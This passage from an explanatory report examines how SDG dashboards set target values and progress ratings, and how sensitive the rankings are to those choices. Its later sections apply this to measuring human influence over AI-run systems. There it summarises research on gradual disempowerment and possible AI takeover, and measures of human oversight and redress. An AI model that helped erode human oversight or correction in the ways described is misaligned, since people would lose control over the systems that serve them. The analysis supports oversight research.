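As an invented example, suppose a country scores 100, 100, 95, 30 and 25 on a goal's five indicators, and any score below 40 is red. Its average is 70, but the goal is red because its two worst indicators are red. This rule matters most for rich countries, which tend to do well on most indicators under a goal and very badly on one or two. Under Goal 2, on hunger, for example, few of their people are undernourished, but their diets and farming are often unsustainable.

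Sachs and colleagues report that the Nordic countries leading the 2026 index face significant challenges on Goals 12 to 15, which cover consumption, climate, oceans and life on land. In 2023 the SDSN rated Nordic countries red on several goals. The dashboard shows these failures, but its colours don't affect the index, so a reader who looks only at the ranking won't see them. The reply therefore answers the criticism of the dashboards but not the criticism of the index.

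The rule has weaknesses. A country that scores 100 on four indicators and 0 on the fifth can't be rated red for the goal, because only one of its two worst indicators is red. Someone who cares about that indicator might reasonably want a red rating. The rule also becomes stricter as a goal gains indicators, because a country has more chances to do badly on two indicators out of 12 than on two out of four. OECD countries are scored on extra indicators, so an OECD country could get a worse colour than another country with identical results on all the worldwide indicators.

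The OECD uses a simpler colour scheme. For each target, it shades countries light blue if they are less than 0.5 units away, medium blue from 0.5 to 1.5 units, and dark blue beyond that. In 2022, members on average had met 10 targets, were within 0.5 units of another 18, and were far from meeting 21 more.

Bands make results easier to read, but they exaggerate small differences near the cutoffs. Target 10.2, on social and political inclusion, was 1.54 units away and made the OECD's list of the most distant targets, while Target 4.5, on disparities in education, just missed it at 1.49. The OECD still discussed Target 4.5 alongside the distant targets and explained why in a note, which suggests it found the result awkward.

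### Whether a country is on track

Distances and colours show where a country is now. Both organisations also judge whether it is moving fast enough to reach its targets by 2030.

The SDSN compares two speeds, one that the country needed and one that it achieved. It counts an indicator as achieved at the threshold for green. If S₂₀₁₅ and S₂₀₂₅ are the country's scores in those years and G is the score at the green threshold, then

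speed needed = (G − S₂₀₁₅) ÷ 15

actual speed = (S₂₀₂₅ − S₂₀₁₅) ÷ 10

Suppose coverage in the invented country rose from 50 percent in 2015 to 60 percent in 2025, raising its score from 20 to 40. If the green threshold is a score of 80, the country needed to gain 4 points a year to reach it by 2030, but it gained only 2. At that rate, its score will be 50 in 2030.

The SDSN shows the result as one of four arrows: green for on track or maintaining achievement, yellow for moderately improving, orange for stagnating and red for decreasing. A country that has already achieved the target but has slipped since 2015 gets an orange arrow, because it may not stay above the threshold. The SDSN looks at the whole period to capture lasting change rather than temporary swings, so a country can have a bad year and keep its green arrow. The rule for the world as a whole is stricter, and an indicator is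 on track only if it has improved both since 2015 and in the most recent year.

The OECD's first method, used in 2019, measured only the direction of change. The OECD calculated a rank correlation between each indicator and the year, which is 1 if every year is better than the one before and −1 if every year is worse. A coefficient above 0.20 counted as progress and one below −0.20 as movement away from the target, provided the result was statistically significant at the 10 percent level. On an indicator of long-run economic growth, Turkey was making progress (0.73), Greece was moving away from the target (−0.97), and Japan showed no consistent trend (−0.15).

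A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, not their size. A country that gained a tenth of a percentage point every year would get a perfect 1, even if it needed another 30 points by 2030. The method also works poorly on short series. The OECD accepted as few as three observations, but three values will be in rising order by chance one time in six, so such a trend could never be significant at the 10 percent level under a strict test.

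In 2022 the OECD therefore added projections. For each country, it runs many simulations that continue the recent pace of change to 2030 with random variation, and counts how many reach the target value.

| Colour | Randomised projections that meet the target | Past trend |
|---|---|---|
| Green | More than 75% | Any |
| Yellow | Less than 75% | Strong and statistically significant |
| Red | Less than 75% | Weak or not statistically significant |

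Red also covers countries moving away from the target, so the OECD must count only trends toward the target as grounds for yellow.

The 75 percent rule requires a country's most likely result to exceed the target by some margin. Suppose the projections for 2030 form a bell curve centred on 93 percent, and the target is 90. If their standard deviation is 3 points, about 84 percent of them reach the target and the country is green. If it is 6 points, only about 69 percent do, and the country is yellow or red although its most likely result is the same. An erratic indicator therefore needs a larger margin than a steady one. The SDSN's method would treat the two cases alike, because it compares average speeds and ignores how much the indicator fluctuated.

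Neither method can predict a change of pace. The OECD warns that its projections leave out the effects of the pandemic and of policies too recent to show up in the data. The projections are still useful for spotting targets that look nearly met but are getting no closer. For example, OECD members were on average only 0.28 units from ending hunger in 2022, but were making no progress or moving away. None of the 21 most distant targets was on track. Among the environmental targets with enough data to judge, only those on drinking water, water quality and forests were on track.

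## Testing how much the results depend on the target values

Anyone who distrusts a target value can recompute the scores with a different one, keeping the indicators, formula and weights the same to isolate the target's effect. The best-known tests of SDG dashboards don't isolate it, because most change the indicators, the averaging method or the weights, and those that change the target values change something else too. These tests still show how easily a ranking can change, and simple arithmetic shows what a new target value would do.

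### The audit of the SDG Index

The SDSN invited the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to audit the 2019 edition of its index, which ranked 162 countries on 85 indicators. Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker (2019), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards*, recalculated the index 4,000 times. Each time, they used either all the indicators or a smaller set that left out the statistically problematic ones, such as homicides and weapons exports, where a few countries have extreme values. They also varied each goal's weight at random by up to 25 percent and averaged the goals with an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

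A geometric mean penalises uneven results. A country that scores 90 on one goal and 10 on another has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30 (the square root of 90 × 10). A country that scores 50 on both goals has a mean of 50 by either method.

For each country, Papadimitriou and colleagues report the range that contains nearly all its ranks. They call these ranges 90 percent intervals in the text and 95 percent intervals in the annex. The average range is about 13 places wide. About 40 percent of countries have a range of ten places or less, and 14 percent have a range of more than 20. Singapore ranked 66th officially, with a range from 43rd to 100th. Bosnia and Herzegovina ranked 69th, with a range from 53rd to 102nd. Switching to the geometric mean moved these two countries down by 26 and 27 places, while the average country moved by about four. Papadimitriou and colleagues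 conclude that the ranks are "fairly robust".

The audit used the same target values in all 4,000 runs, so it doesn't test how much the results depend on them. Papadimitriou and colleagues questioned how the SDSN handles extreme values. They would have adjusted the data only for indicators that needed it, whereas the SDSN keeps fixed upper and lower bounds for every indicator so that results stay comparable. The SDSN acknowledges in its 2026 methodology that the choice of bounds can affect the ranking, but the sensitivity tests it describes there cover averaging and weighting.

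### How to read differences in rank

The SDSN also draws on the audit to advise readers comparing countries not to treat a difference of two or three places as significant, though a difference of ten places may be meaningful. "Significant" here means that the difference would probably remain if the index were built in other reasonable ways. It doesn't refer to sampling error, as it would in an opinion poll.

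Small differences in rank mean little, partly because the scores are close together. In the 2026 index, 169 countries score between 39.9 and 87.4, so countries next to each other in the ranking are on average 0.28 points apart. A country that gained one point could pass three or four others.

The advice is a useful rule of thumb, but it can be wrong in either direction. Denmark and Sweden came first and second in 2019, and each has a range of one place, so the one-place difference between them is very robust. Iceland and Luxembourg were 20 places apart, at 14th and 34th, but their ranges overlap (11th to 24th and 14th to 39th). The overlap doesn't prove that their order is uncertain, because a change in method may move both countries in the same direction. Counting how often Iceland ranks above Luxembourg in the 4,000 runs would be a better test.

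Ranges also tend to be wider in the middle of the ranking, so a ten-place gap means less there than near the top or bottom. A country's official rank isn't always near the middle of its range. The United Kingdom officially ranked 13th, but its median rank in the test was 8.5.

Even a robust overall rank may be a poor guide to how a country does on a particular goal. Denmark ranked first overall but 143rd on responsible consumption and production, while the Central African Republic ranked last overall but second on climate action. On each of the 17 goals, at least 56 percent of countries rank more than ten places away from their overall rank.

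The SDSN still gives this advice in 2026, although the index now has 101 worldwide indicators instead of 85. The advice also accounts only for the choices that Papadimitriou and colleagues varied, so errors in the data or different target values could make the ranges wider.

### Comparing different methods

Miola and Schiltz (2019), in *Measuring sustainable development goals performance*, ranked the EU's 28 member states of the time on each goal in five ways:

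| Measure | Indicators | Uses target values |
|---|---|---|
| SDG Index | 88 | Yes |
| Simple average | 145 | No |
| Projection to 2030 | 145 | No |
| Simple average, only indicators with targets | 85 | No |
| OECD's distance to target | 85 | Yes |

The simple average places each country on a scale from the worst result in the EU to the best. For the last two measures, Miola and Schiltz kept the 85 indicators for which they could find a target value in the UN text, other agreements, EU policy or earlier research.

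Comparing the last two measures comes closest to testing the target values, because both use the same indicators. Measuring countries against policy targets instead of the best EU result left their order almost the same on most goals, and identical on poverty, hunger and cities. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because the OECD's formula also divides by the standard deviation and ignores any result beyond the target. But it suggests that the order of countries depends less on target values than one might expect.

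The choice of indicators mattered more. Cutting the set from 145 indicators to the 85 with targets made little difference on most goals, but on climate action and life on land the rankings from the two sets were negatively correlated. For climate action, Miola and Schiltz had found target values for only 3 of the 11 indicators. A missing target value can therefore affect a ranking more than the choice between two available values, because it removes the whole indicator.

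Slovakia's and Luxembourg's rankings varied by 15 to 20 places out of 28 across the five measures, while Italy's and Portugal's hardly changed. Miola and Schiltz conclude that a country's relative position "depends almost entirely on the chosen method and indicators". That claim seems too strong, because they also report that most of the rankings are consistent. They would rather not rank countries at all, and think each government should set its own targets and choose indicators that suit those targets.

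A comparison by members of the SDG Index team found much less agreement. Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues (2020), in *How Is Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals Measured?*, looked at four assessments of the EU:

| Assessment | Indicators | EU countries | Target values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSN, European edition | 113 | 28 | Yes |
| OECD | 132 | 23 | Yes |
| Eurostat | 99 | 28 | For some indicators |
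| ASviS, an Italian sustainability alliance | 77 | 28 | No |

Two sets of correlations show how closely the assessments agree. The SDSN and the OECD both use target values, but their results were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.06. The closest agreement was between Eurostat and ASviS, at 0.91 and 0.95, probably because ASviS takes its indicators from Eurostat. The SDSN and the OECD differ in their indicators, target values and formulas, so these correlations can't show how much of their disagreement comes from the targets.

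In its 2019 study, the OECD compared its own data with the UN's for 59 indicators and found a strong correlation for more than four-fifths of them. It also recalculated countries' distances from the target for neglected tropical diseases without Mexico, whose figure is extreme. Only Turkey, Israel and Australia moved more than 0.1 standard deviations further from the target. The OECD did not try other target values in either check.

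*How to measure distance to SDG targets anywhere* (Cohen and Shinwell, 2020) adapts the OECD's method for use in other countries, shows how different methodological choices affect the results, and applies the method to selected Latin American countries. Applying the OECD's rules to a new region can change both the best-performer benchmarks and the standard deviation. Either change could alter Chile's distance from a target, even if Chile's data stayed the same.

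Other researchers have focused on how to combine the goals. *New analytical model reveals two-speed progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals* describes research that scores EU countries on 102 indicators for 2019. The research builds on the "benefit of the doubt" approach, which gives each country the weights most favorable to it. Neither this research nor the veto test in *The Unsustainable Development Index* is mainly about target values.

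### Contradictory results from the same target

Two methods can also give different results from the same data and target value. Gennari and D'Orazio (2020), statisticians at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), warn that international organisations use different methods to judge whether countries will meet a target, sometimes with contradictory results.

One reason is that they project trends differently. Gennari (2021) explains in *Measuring Progress toward SDG Targets* that the SDSN assumes an indicator changes by the same amount each year, while the FAO and Eurostat assume it changes by the same percentage. In an invented example, a rate fell from 40 percent in 2015 to 26 percent in 2025, and the target for 2030 is 20 percent. The SDSN's method projects 19 percent in 2030, which meets the target, while the other method projects about 21 percent, which misses it.

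same amount each year: 26 − 5 × 1.4 = 19 (target met)

same percentage each year: 26 × (26 ÷ 40)^(5/10) ≈ 21 (target missed)

Gennari and D'Orazio also object to statisticians setting target values at all. In *A note on assessing progress towards the SDG targets* (D’Orazio and Gennari, 2021), they argue that policymakers have already defined the targets and that statisticians should only assess progress towards them. If an indicator has no target value, the FAO divides countries into five equal groups by their results and reports each country's group. Gennari adds that a target may not make sense for some indicators, such as forest area as a share of land.

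Like the percentile ranks in the SDSN's draft index, the FAO's groups can't show whether even the top countries are doing well enough. The FAO's statisticians also still choose some target values themselves. The UN's target for undernourishment is zero, but they sensibly use 2.5 percent, because the FAO's estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish lower figures from zero. The FAO's growth formula also wouldn't work with a target of zero.

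D'Orazio and Gennari also show that a region can appear to meet a target that many of its countries miss. In 2018 Eastern Asia as a whole had met the FAO's target for undernourishment, but two of its five countries had not met it or come very close. Latin America and the Caribbean was rated very close to the target, but 12 of its 28 countries were further away. D'Orazio and Gennari therefore recommend publishing each regional result with the share of countries that still have to improve.

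### How a new target value affects scores and ranks

On the SDSN's scale, changing the target value while keeping the lower bound the same multiplies the score of every country that falls short of both targets by the same number:

new score = old score × (old target − lower bound) ÷ (new target − lower bound)

These countries therefore stay in the same order on that indicator. The order changes only at the top, where countries that reach the target tie at 100. A stricter target can separate them, and an easier one can add more countries to the tie.

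Changing an indicator's target value affects the overall index much like changing the indicator's weight. Lowering the target for fine particles from 10 to 5 multiplies most scores by 0.94, which has the same effect on differences between countries as cutting the indicator's weight by 6 percent. Papadimitriou and colleagues changed the goals' weights by up to 25 percent, so their audit is indirect evidence that small changes in target values wouldn't greatly affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the effect of large changes, which can give many countries a full score or take it away.

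On the OECD's scale, a stricter target adds the same distance for every country that had not met the old one. This has little effect on the order of countries, but it can change which targets a country appears furthest from. Suppose a country is 1.0 units from its target on waste and 0.8 from its target on smoking. If a stricter smoking target adds 0.4 units, the country is now further from its smoking target than from its waste target. The OECD wants governments to use its study to compare targets, so a test of its target values should focus on changes in the order of targets within each country.

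### A procedure for testing target values

A statistician could test a dashboard's target values as follows:

1. For each indicator, list every target value that has a reasonable defence, such as a number in the UN text, a treaty limit, universal coverage or the average of the best performers.
2. Recompute the results with each value, keeping the data, the weights and the lower bound or standard deviation the same.
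3. Report each country's highest and lowest score and rank.
4. List the countries whose colour changes.

The SDSN sets its colour thresholds separately from its target values, so the fourth step requires trying other thresholds too.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' summary data are enough to do part of this for fine particles. In the 2019 index, the lower bound was 87 micrograms per cubic metre, the average country was at 28.3 and the cleanest was at 5.9. There are at least four defensible target values:

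| Target value | Score of the cleanest country | Score of a country at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (old WHO guideline) | 100 | 76.2 |
| 6.3 (SDSN) | 100 | 72.7 |
| 5 (current WHO guideline) | 98.9 | 71.6 |
| 4.94 (best OECD countries) | 98.8 | 71.5 |

The choice of target changes the average country's score for fine particles by less than 5 points. Lowering the target from 10 to 5 most affects a country at exactly 10, whose score drops from 100 to 93.9. Fine particles were one of three indicators for the goal on cities, which is one of the 17 goals, so the country's overall score would fall by 6.1 ÷ 3 ÷ 17, or about 0.12 points. That is less than half the average gap between countries ranked next to each other in the 2026 index.

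The colours are much more sensitive than the ranking. If the SDSN lowered the limit for green from 10, its value in 2022, to 5, the ranking would barely change, but no country in these data would be green for air quality, because even the cleanest is at 5.9.

The same calculation for two other indicators shows how much depends on the number of indicators in a goal:

| Indicator | Target values compared | Largest change in indicator score | Indicators in the goal | Largest change in index |
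|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 5 and 10 | 6.1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Neonatal mortality | 1.1 and 12 | 28.2 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Income inequality (Gini) | 27.5 and 30 | 7.0 | 1 | 0.41 |

On neonatal mortality, a country at the average of 12.8 deaths per 1,000 births scores 70 with the SDSN's target and 97 with the UN's, so a reader could see either a serious problem or almost none. But the index hardly changes, because the health goal had 14 indicators. Inequality was the only indicator for its goal, so even a small change in its target has over three times the effect on the index. (The alternative value of 30 comes from van Vuuren and colleagues, who used the ordinary Gini index, while the SDSN adjusts it for top incomes.)

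These calculations change one target value at a time. Small effects on 85 indicators could add up for some countries and cancel out for others, so a full test would also need to change many targets at once. The SDSN publishes its country data, so anyone could run the index thousands of times, each time choosing at random among the defensible target values for each indicator.

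## Choosing indicators of human influence over AI-run systems

The OECD and the SDSN could start from a list of indicators that the UN's statisticians had drawn up. No such list exists for human influence over AI-run systems, but research on how people might lose that influence offers some candidates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually replace people in the economy, culture and the state until they have little influence over any of them, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

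### How people could lose influence gradually

Large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately press them to, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may matter even more. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Customs and beliefs need people to pass them on, so the most destructive ones have tended to die out along with the communities that held them.

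If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Nobody has to intend the result, since each step can be a sensible choice for whoever takes it. The loss of human influence can also spread from the economy to politics, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for laws that allow more of it.

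Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, energy or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. The paper claims the loss of human influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

Relative disempowerment would be hard to see on an ordinary dashboard. GDP would grow, public services might improve and crime might fall. In the paper's simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A statistician who used wages as an indicator of human influence would therefore report improvement for most of the transition.

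### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues respond to several objections, including that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with others, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. This reply depends on that forecast about AI being right.

A second objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. The reply is that their means of stopping it would be weakening too. For example, a government that wanted to protect jobs would face companies with more money to spend on lobbying, and competition from countries that had automated faster.

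Perhaps the best objection is that a healthy institution can make up for a failing one. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They point to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Pensioners are another partial exception, because many live on state payments and politicians still court their votes. But they live in countries that still need workers and taxpayers, so this doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

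Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would probably accept this, since they worry that such powers could continue to exist formally but stop working. Indicators based on either paper would therefore measure much the same thing, namely whether people's powers over AI-run systems still work.

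### The proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for the economy, culture and politics. Before setting target values for them, a statistician would have to check that each has a normative direction. Most of the proposals have a presumed direction that can mislead:

| Proposed measure | Presumed sign of more human influence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Higher | It rises if profits fall faster than wages |
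| AI's share of GDP | Lower | It also grows when people own and direct the AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Lower | Managers may approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Human-made share of widely consumed content | Higher | Algorithms may still choose what people see |
| Complexity of legislation | Lower | A one-line law can give a minister unlimited power |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Lower | Human officials can be just as hard to challenge |

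For labour's share, suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 in profits (all figures are invented). If a recession cuts profits to 30, or if AI instead raises wages to 80 and profits to 120, the share becomes:

recession: 60 ÷ (60 + 30) = 67%

AI boom: 80 ÷ (80 + 120) = 40%

Labour's share of income rises in the recession, although no worker has gained anything, and falls in the boom, although wages are up by a third. Kulveit and colleagues would see the boom as a relative loss of influence, and they may be right, because the owners of capital now receive most of the income. But that depends on who the owners are. If everyone held shares in AI companies through a pension fund, people would still receive the profits. The paper cites an argument that even ownership may not be enough to keep influence, because the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the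 wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

AI's share of GDP is harder to calculate. National accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want AI to be a third category. If an accountant does a client's taxes with AI, someone has to decide how much of the fee to attribute to the AI.

The share of content made by humans has a different weakness, because it could stay high even as people have less and less say over what others watch and read. In the paper's scenario, human creators might increasingly work for an audience of AI systems, much as many now tailor their videos to recommendation algorithms.

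The paper also proposes tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, how deep people's relationships with AI become, and how well AI can sway people's emotions. Its last political measure is how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. A higher value is more clearly better for this measure than for any of the others, but the measure is closer to a restatement of the problem than to a statistic.

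Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well they serve people. Research on deaths provides one for air pollution. Culture has no obvious equivalent, because it shapes the preferences a statistician would use to judge it. People who grew up with AI-run media, for example, might be happy with it even if it served them badly.

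Satisfaction is also different from influence. A benefits office that paid generously and ignored every complaint would please most claimants without giving them any power over it.

### Who decides and who can reverse the decision

The simplest measure of human influence would be the share of decisions that people make, but it can give a system a higher score even when the people it affects have less influence over it. Suppose staff at one benefits office decide every claim, which takes nine months, and claimants can't appeal. At a second office, AI decides every claim within a day, and anyone who disagrees can have the decision reviewed within a week by an official with the authority to change it. The first office scores 100 percent and the second scores zero, yet claimants have more influence over the second. Hiring more staff at the first office to make the same decisions in the same way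 would speed up claims without giving claimants more influence.

A working power to reverse a decision has a clearer direction. The indicator still needs careful wording, because reversing correct decisions at random helps no one. It should measure how often people can get a wrong decision corrected. The number of reversals alone doesn't show this, since a low number could mean either that few decisions were wrong or that few wrong decisions were corrected. A statistician could instead take decisions that an independent check had found to be wrong and count how many the office corrected after a complaint.

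That would cover individual cases, but the argument about gradual disempowerment is mostly about larger ones. Every claimant might be able to correct an error in their own file while parliament had lost the practical ability to change the rules that the AI applies. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions suggest measuring influence at more than one level:

| Level | Power to measure | Evidence that it works |
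|---|---|---|
| Single decision | A person can get an error corrected | Corrections of known errors |
| Rule | An elected body can change what the system aims for | Changes that took effect after a vote |
| Whole system | An institution can replace or switch off the system | Successful trial runs without it |

Evidence for each level has to come from people using the power, because a law can grant a power that nobody can exercise. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which oversight boards still meet but can't control the AI systems that carry out policy. An office that has dismissed all its caseworkers may have the legal right to switch off its AI but be unable to make payments without it.

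Even with good evidence at all these levels, a high score would not prove that people were well served. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, for example, whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. A dashboard should therefore report human influence separately from welfare.

### Two official indicators

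Two SDG indicators are closely related to human influence over AI-run systems. One is indicator 10.4.1, labour's share of GDP, which the UN uses to track policies for greater equality. The OECD sets no target value for it, while the UN's technical annex treats any increase as progress. In the SDSN's 2019 index, the only worldwide indicator for the inequality goal was the Gini coefficient, so labour's share was not part of that goal's score.

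The OECD's caution makes even more sense if the indicator is a proxy for human influence. Setting a target value of 60 percent, roughly labour's long-run share of income in the United States according to Kulveit and colleagues, would mean assuming that the American division of income is right for every country. It would also penalise a country whose citizens had voted to automate work and share the proceeds. A fall in labour's share is still worth watching, without a target value, as a warning that an economy depends less on people.

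Indicator 16.7.2 is the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive. It has a much clearer direction and comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about. It isn't clear whether the SDSN or the OECD scores it. Under the SDSN's rules, the target value could be 100 percent if everyone is owed a say in decisions, or otherwise the average of the top five countries. The OECD would probably use the 90th percentile of its members, unless it found a suitable value in an agreement.

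The indicator measures belief, which would be a problem for both methods. Some of the highest results might come from countries where people are afraid to complain to an interviewer, which would raise the best-performer benchmark. AI makes this problem worse, because a persuasive system could convince people that officials were listening when they weren't. The indicator also covers decision-making in general, so a change in the score might have nothing to do with AI. It would be most useful alongside evidence of corrected errors, because if confidence rose while corrections fell, something would probably be wrong.

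### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa already publishes a dashboard of how governments deal with AI, the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its second edition scores 135 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 100. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, explain how they built it. Researchers in each country collected evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked it.

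The index has five equally weighted dimensions. They cover inclusion, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety and trust, and the government's own use of AI. Each dimension combines three groups of indicators, or "pillars":

| Pillar | Indicators | Weight | What scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 17 | 60% | The maximum number of points available |
| Civil society engagement | 5 | 10% | The best result in the data for four indicators, the maximum number of points for the fifth |
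| Enabling conditions, such as the rule of law | 15 | 30% | The best result in the data |

A 38th indicator lowers the final score of countries whose governments have used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy.

Most of the indicators therefore use the best performers to set the top of the scale, but these indicators do not carry most of the weight. On policy, a score of 100 depends on a points system that Adeleke and colleagues designed. Each policy indicator is worth up to 22 points, of which 16 are for laws, strategies and other "frameworks" and 6 are for government initiatives. A binding law that meets every criterion gets the full 16 points, so with no initiatives it scores 73 out of 100. A non-binding guideline gets at most 9 points, but three initiatives, which may be training programmes, would raise that to 15, or a score of 68. A guideline with three training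 programmes can thus score almost as high as a comprehensive law that the government has done nothing to implement, and either could leave people with no practical way to change a decision.

The two policy indicators closest to human influence are human oversight and access to redress. Each is one of four policy indicators in its dimension, so its share of the overall score before the penalty is:

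1/5 × 0.6 × 1/4 = 3%

The share of a country's electricity from low-carbon sources also gets a weight of 3 percent, because it is one of only two enabling conditions in its dimension. Removing it changed the rankings more than removing any other indicator, even though it has very little to do with whether anyone can challenge an AI-run system.

Countries can also score points without any policy on AI. Kosovo, for example, scores zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall, nearly all of it from enabling conditions.

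The index's statistical audit tested several ways of setting the values that score 0 and 100, which the audit of the SDG Index did not. The choice among them affected the rankings less than changing the weights or switching to a geometric mean. This fits the earlier evidence that country rankings depend less on target values than on other choices.

### Results and the penalty

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of about 35. Norway comes first with 75.3 and South Sudan last with 4.0. AI use in public service has the lowest average of the five dimensions, at 31.

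Results for the most relevant policy indicators show how many countries have written something down and how many have done something:

| Policy indicator | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 53% | 26% |
| Access to redress | 43% | 24% |
| Disclosure of the government's own AI systems | 18% | 16% |

Some of the frameworks give people legal powers. The Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Under Ethiopian law, people can ask for a human to intervene in a fully automated decision. Adams and colleagues count 76 cases in which a country gained binding rules on a topic since the first edition, and they attribute 51 of these to the EU's AI Act and other EU rules. A large part of the world's apparent progress thus comes from one parliament's legislation,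 counted separately for each of 21 member states and for each topic.

Initiatives to implement a framework are a weak sign that people have powers over AI systems that work in practice. Among countries with a framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops to implement it, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body. Training may help officials question an AI system's output, but an oversight body is more likely to be able to overrule it.

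The penalty is the part of the index closest to recording what governments actually do with AI. It covers seven kinds of use, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. One documented kind lowers a country's score by 4 percent, two by 7 percent, three by 9 percent, and four or more by 10 percent. It affected 35 countries and decided who came first:

| Country | Score before the penalty | Final score | Final rank |
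|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 69.5 | 5 |
| France | 75.6 | 70.3 | 4 |
| Norway | 75.3 | 75.3 | 1 |

Adeleke and colleagues intend the penalty to stop good results elsewhere from making up for such failures, but a maximum of 10 percent can't ensure that. The Netherlands loses the full 10 percent and still ranks fifth. Because the penalty is a percentage, it also takes more points from countries with high scores. China loses the same 10 percent, but that is only 4.8 points, compared with 7.7 for the Netherlands.

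The penalty also depends on what journalists and campaigners uncover. Turkmenistan, one of the most closed countries in the world, has no penalty. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may look worse because more evidence is available, and that a country engaged in serious violations can still score relatively well. They keep the indicator because they think responsible government includes refraining from harmful uses of AI, which seems right. But a lack of documented cases shouldn't count as evidence of good conduct.

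### What is still missing

The index mostly measures which policies have been adopted, with some evidence of activity and a background score for general conditions. In the methodology, Adeleke and colleagues state that it doesn't directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims, and that it doesn't measure the real-world impact of AI on rights, democracy or society. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, claims more for the index in a foreword to the results, writing that it looks at whether protections reach people, "not simply whether they exist on paper". The OECD found that nature declined even though its members had adopted biodiversity policies, which is a reason not to treat a score based mostly on policies as a measure of outcomes.

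A few of the enabling conditions do measure outcomes. One, from the research project Varieties of Democracy, is an index of how well civil society and the media can hold a government to account. But the index covers government in general, so a country could score well even if nobody there could get an automated benefits decision changed.

Adams and colleagues describe their index as the largest effort to collect global data on responsible AI. If it has no figures on how often people succeed in changing what an AI-run system does, comparable figures for many countries probably don't exist. They would also be difficult to collect, because calculating the share of wrong decisions that an office corrects requires knowing which offices use AI. Only 24 of the 135 countries have any framework for disclosing the government's own systems. A measure of corrected decisions therefore has little chance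 of meeting the SDSN's data coverage requirement at present.

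## A worked example of target values for human influence

Without comparable figures on human influence over AI-run systems, this example uses invented ones to show how each kind of target value would behave. The indicator is the share of people affected by an automated public decision who can get it reviewed by an official able to reverse it. The decision might be the refusal of a benefit or a school place. People who could ask for a review count toward the share even if they are content with the decision. People whose only contact is an official who can explain the decision but not change it don't count.

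### Ten societies that all lose 20 points

Ten societies start at different levels. Over the next five years each loses 20 points, perhaps because their governments buy similar software and dismiss the staff who used to handle complaints. (All the data are invented.)

first year: 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 55, 50, 40, 30

five years later: 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 40, 35, 30, 20, 10

With so few societies, the lowest one can set the lower bound, which falls from 30 to 10. The average of the top five falls from 80 to 60. The society that drops from 60 to 40 gets these scores on the SDSN's scale:

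first year: 100 × (60 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 60

five years later, both bounds recalculated: 100 × (40 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 60

five years later, both bounds frozen: 100 × (40 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 20

| Target value | Lower bound | Score in the first year | Score five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five average, recalculated | Recalculated | 60 | 60 |
| Top-five average, frozen at 80 | Frozen at 30 | 60 | 20 |
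| Expert threshold of 90 | Frozen at 30 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Universal target of 100 | Frozen at 30 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Universal target of 100 | Recalculated | 42.9 | 33.3 |

In the first row, a third of the people who could get a review no longer can, but the score hasn't changed. The other nine societies also keep their scores, so the two editions of the dashboard would look identical. The last row shows that fixing the target value isn't enough if the lower bound still moves. The society loses fewer than 10 points because the worst society has also become worse.

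The OECD's method has the same weakness. When every society loses the same amount, the standard deviation stays at 18.85. With the top-five average as the target value, the distances are:

first year: (80 − 60) ÷ 18.85 = 1.06 units

five years later, benchmark recalculated: (60 − 40) ÷ 18.85 = 1.06 units

five years later, benchmark frozen: (80 − 40) ÷ 18.85 = 2.12 units

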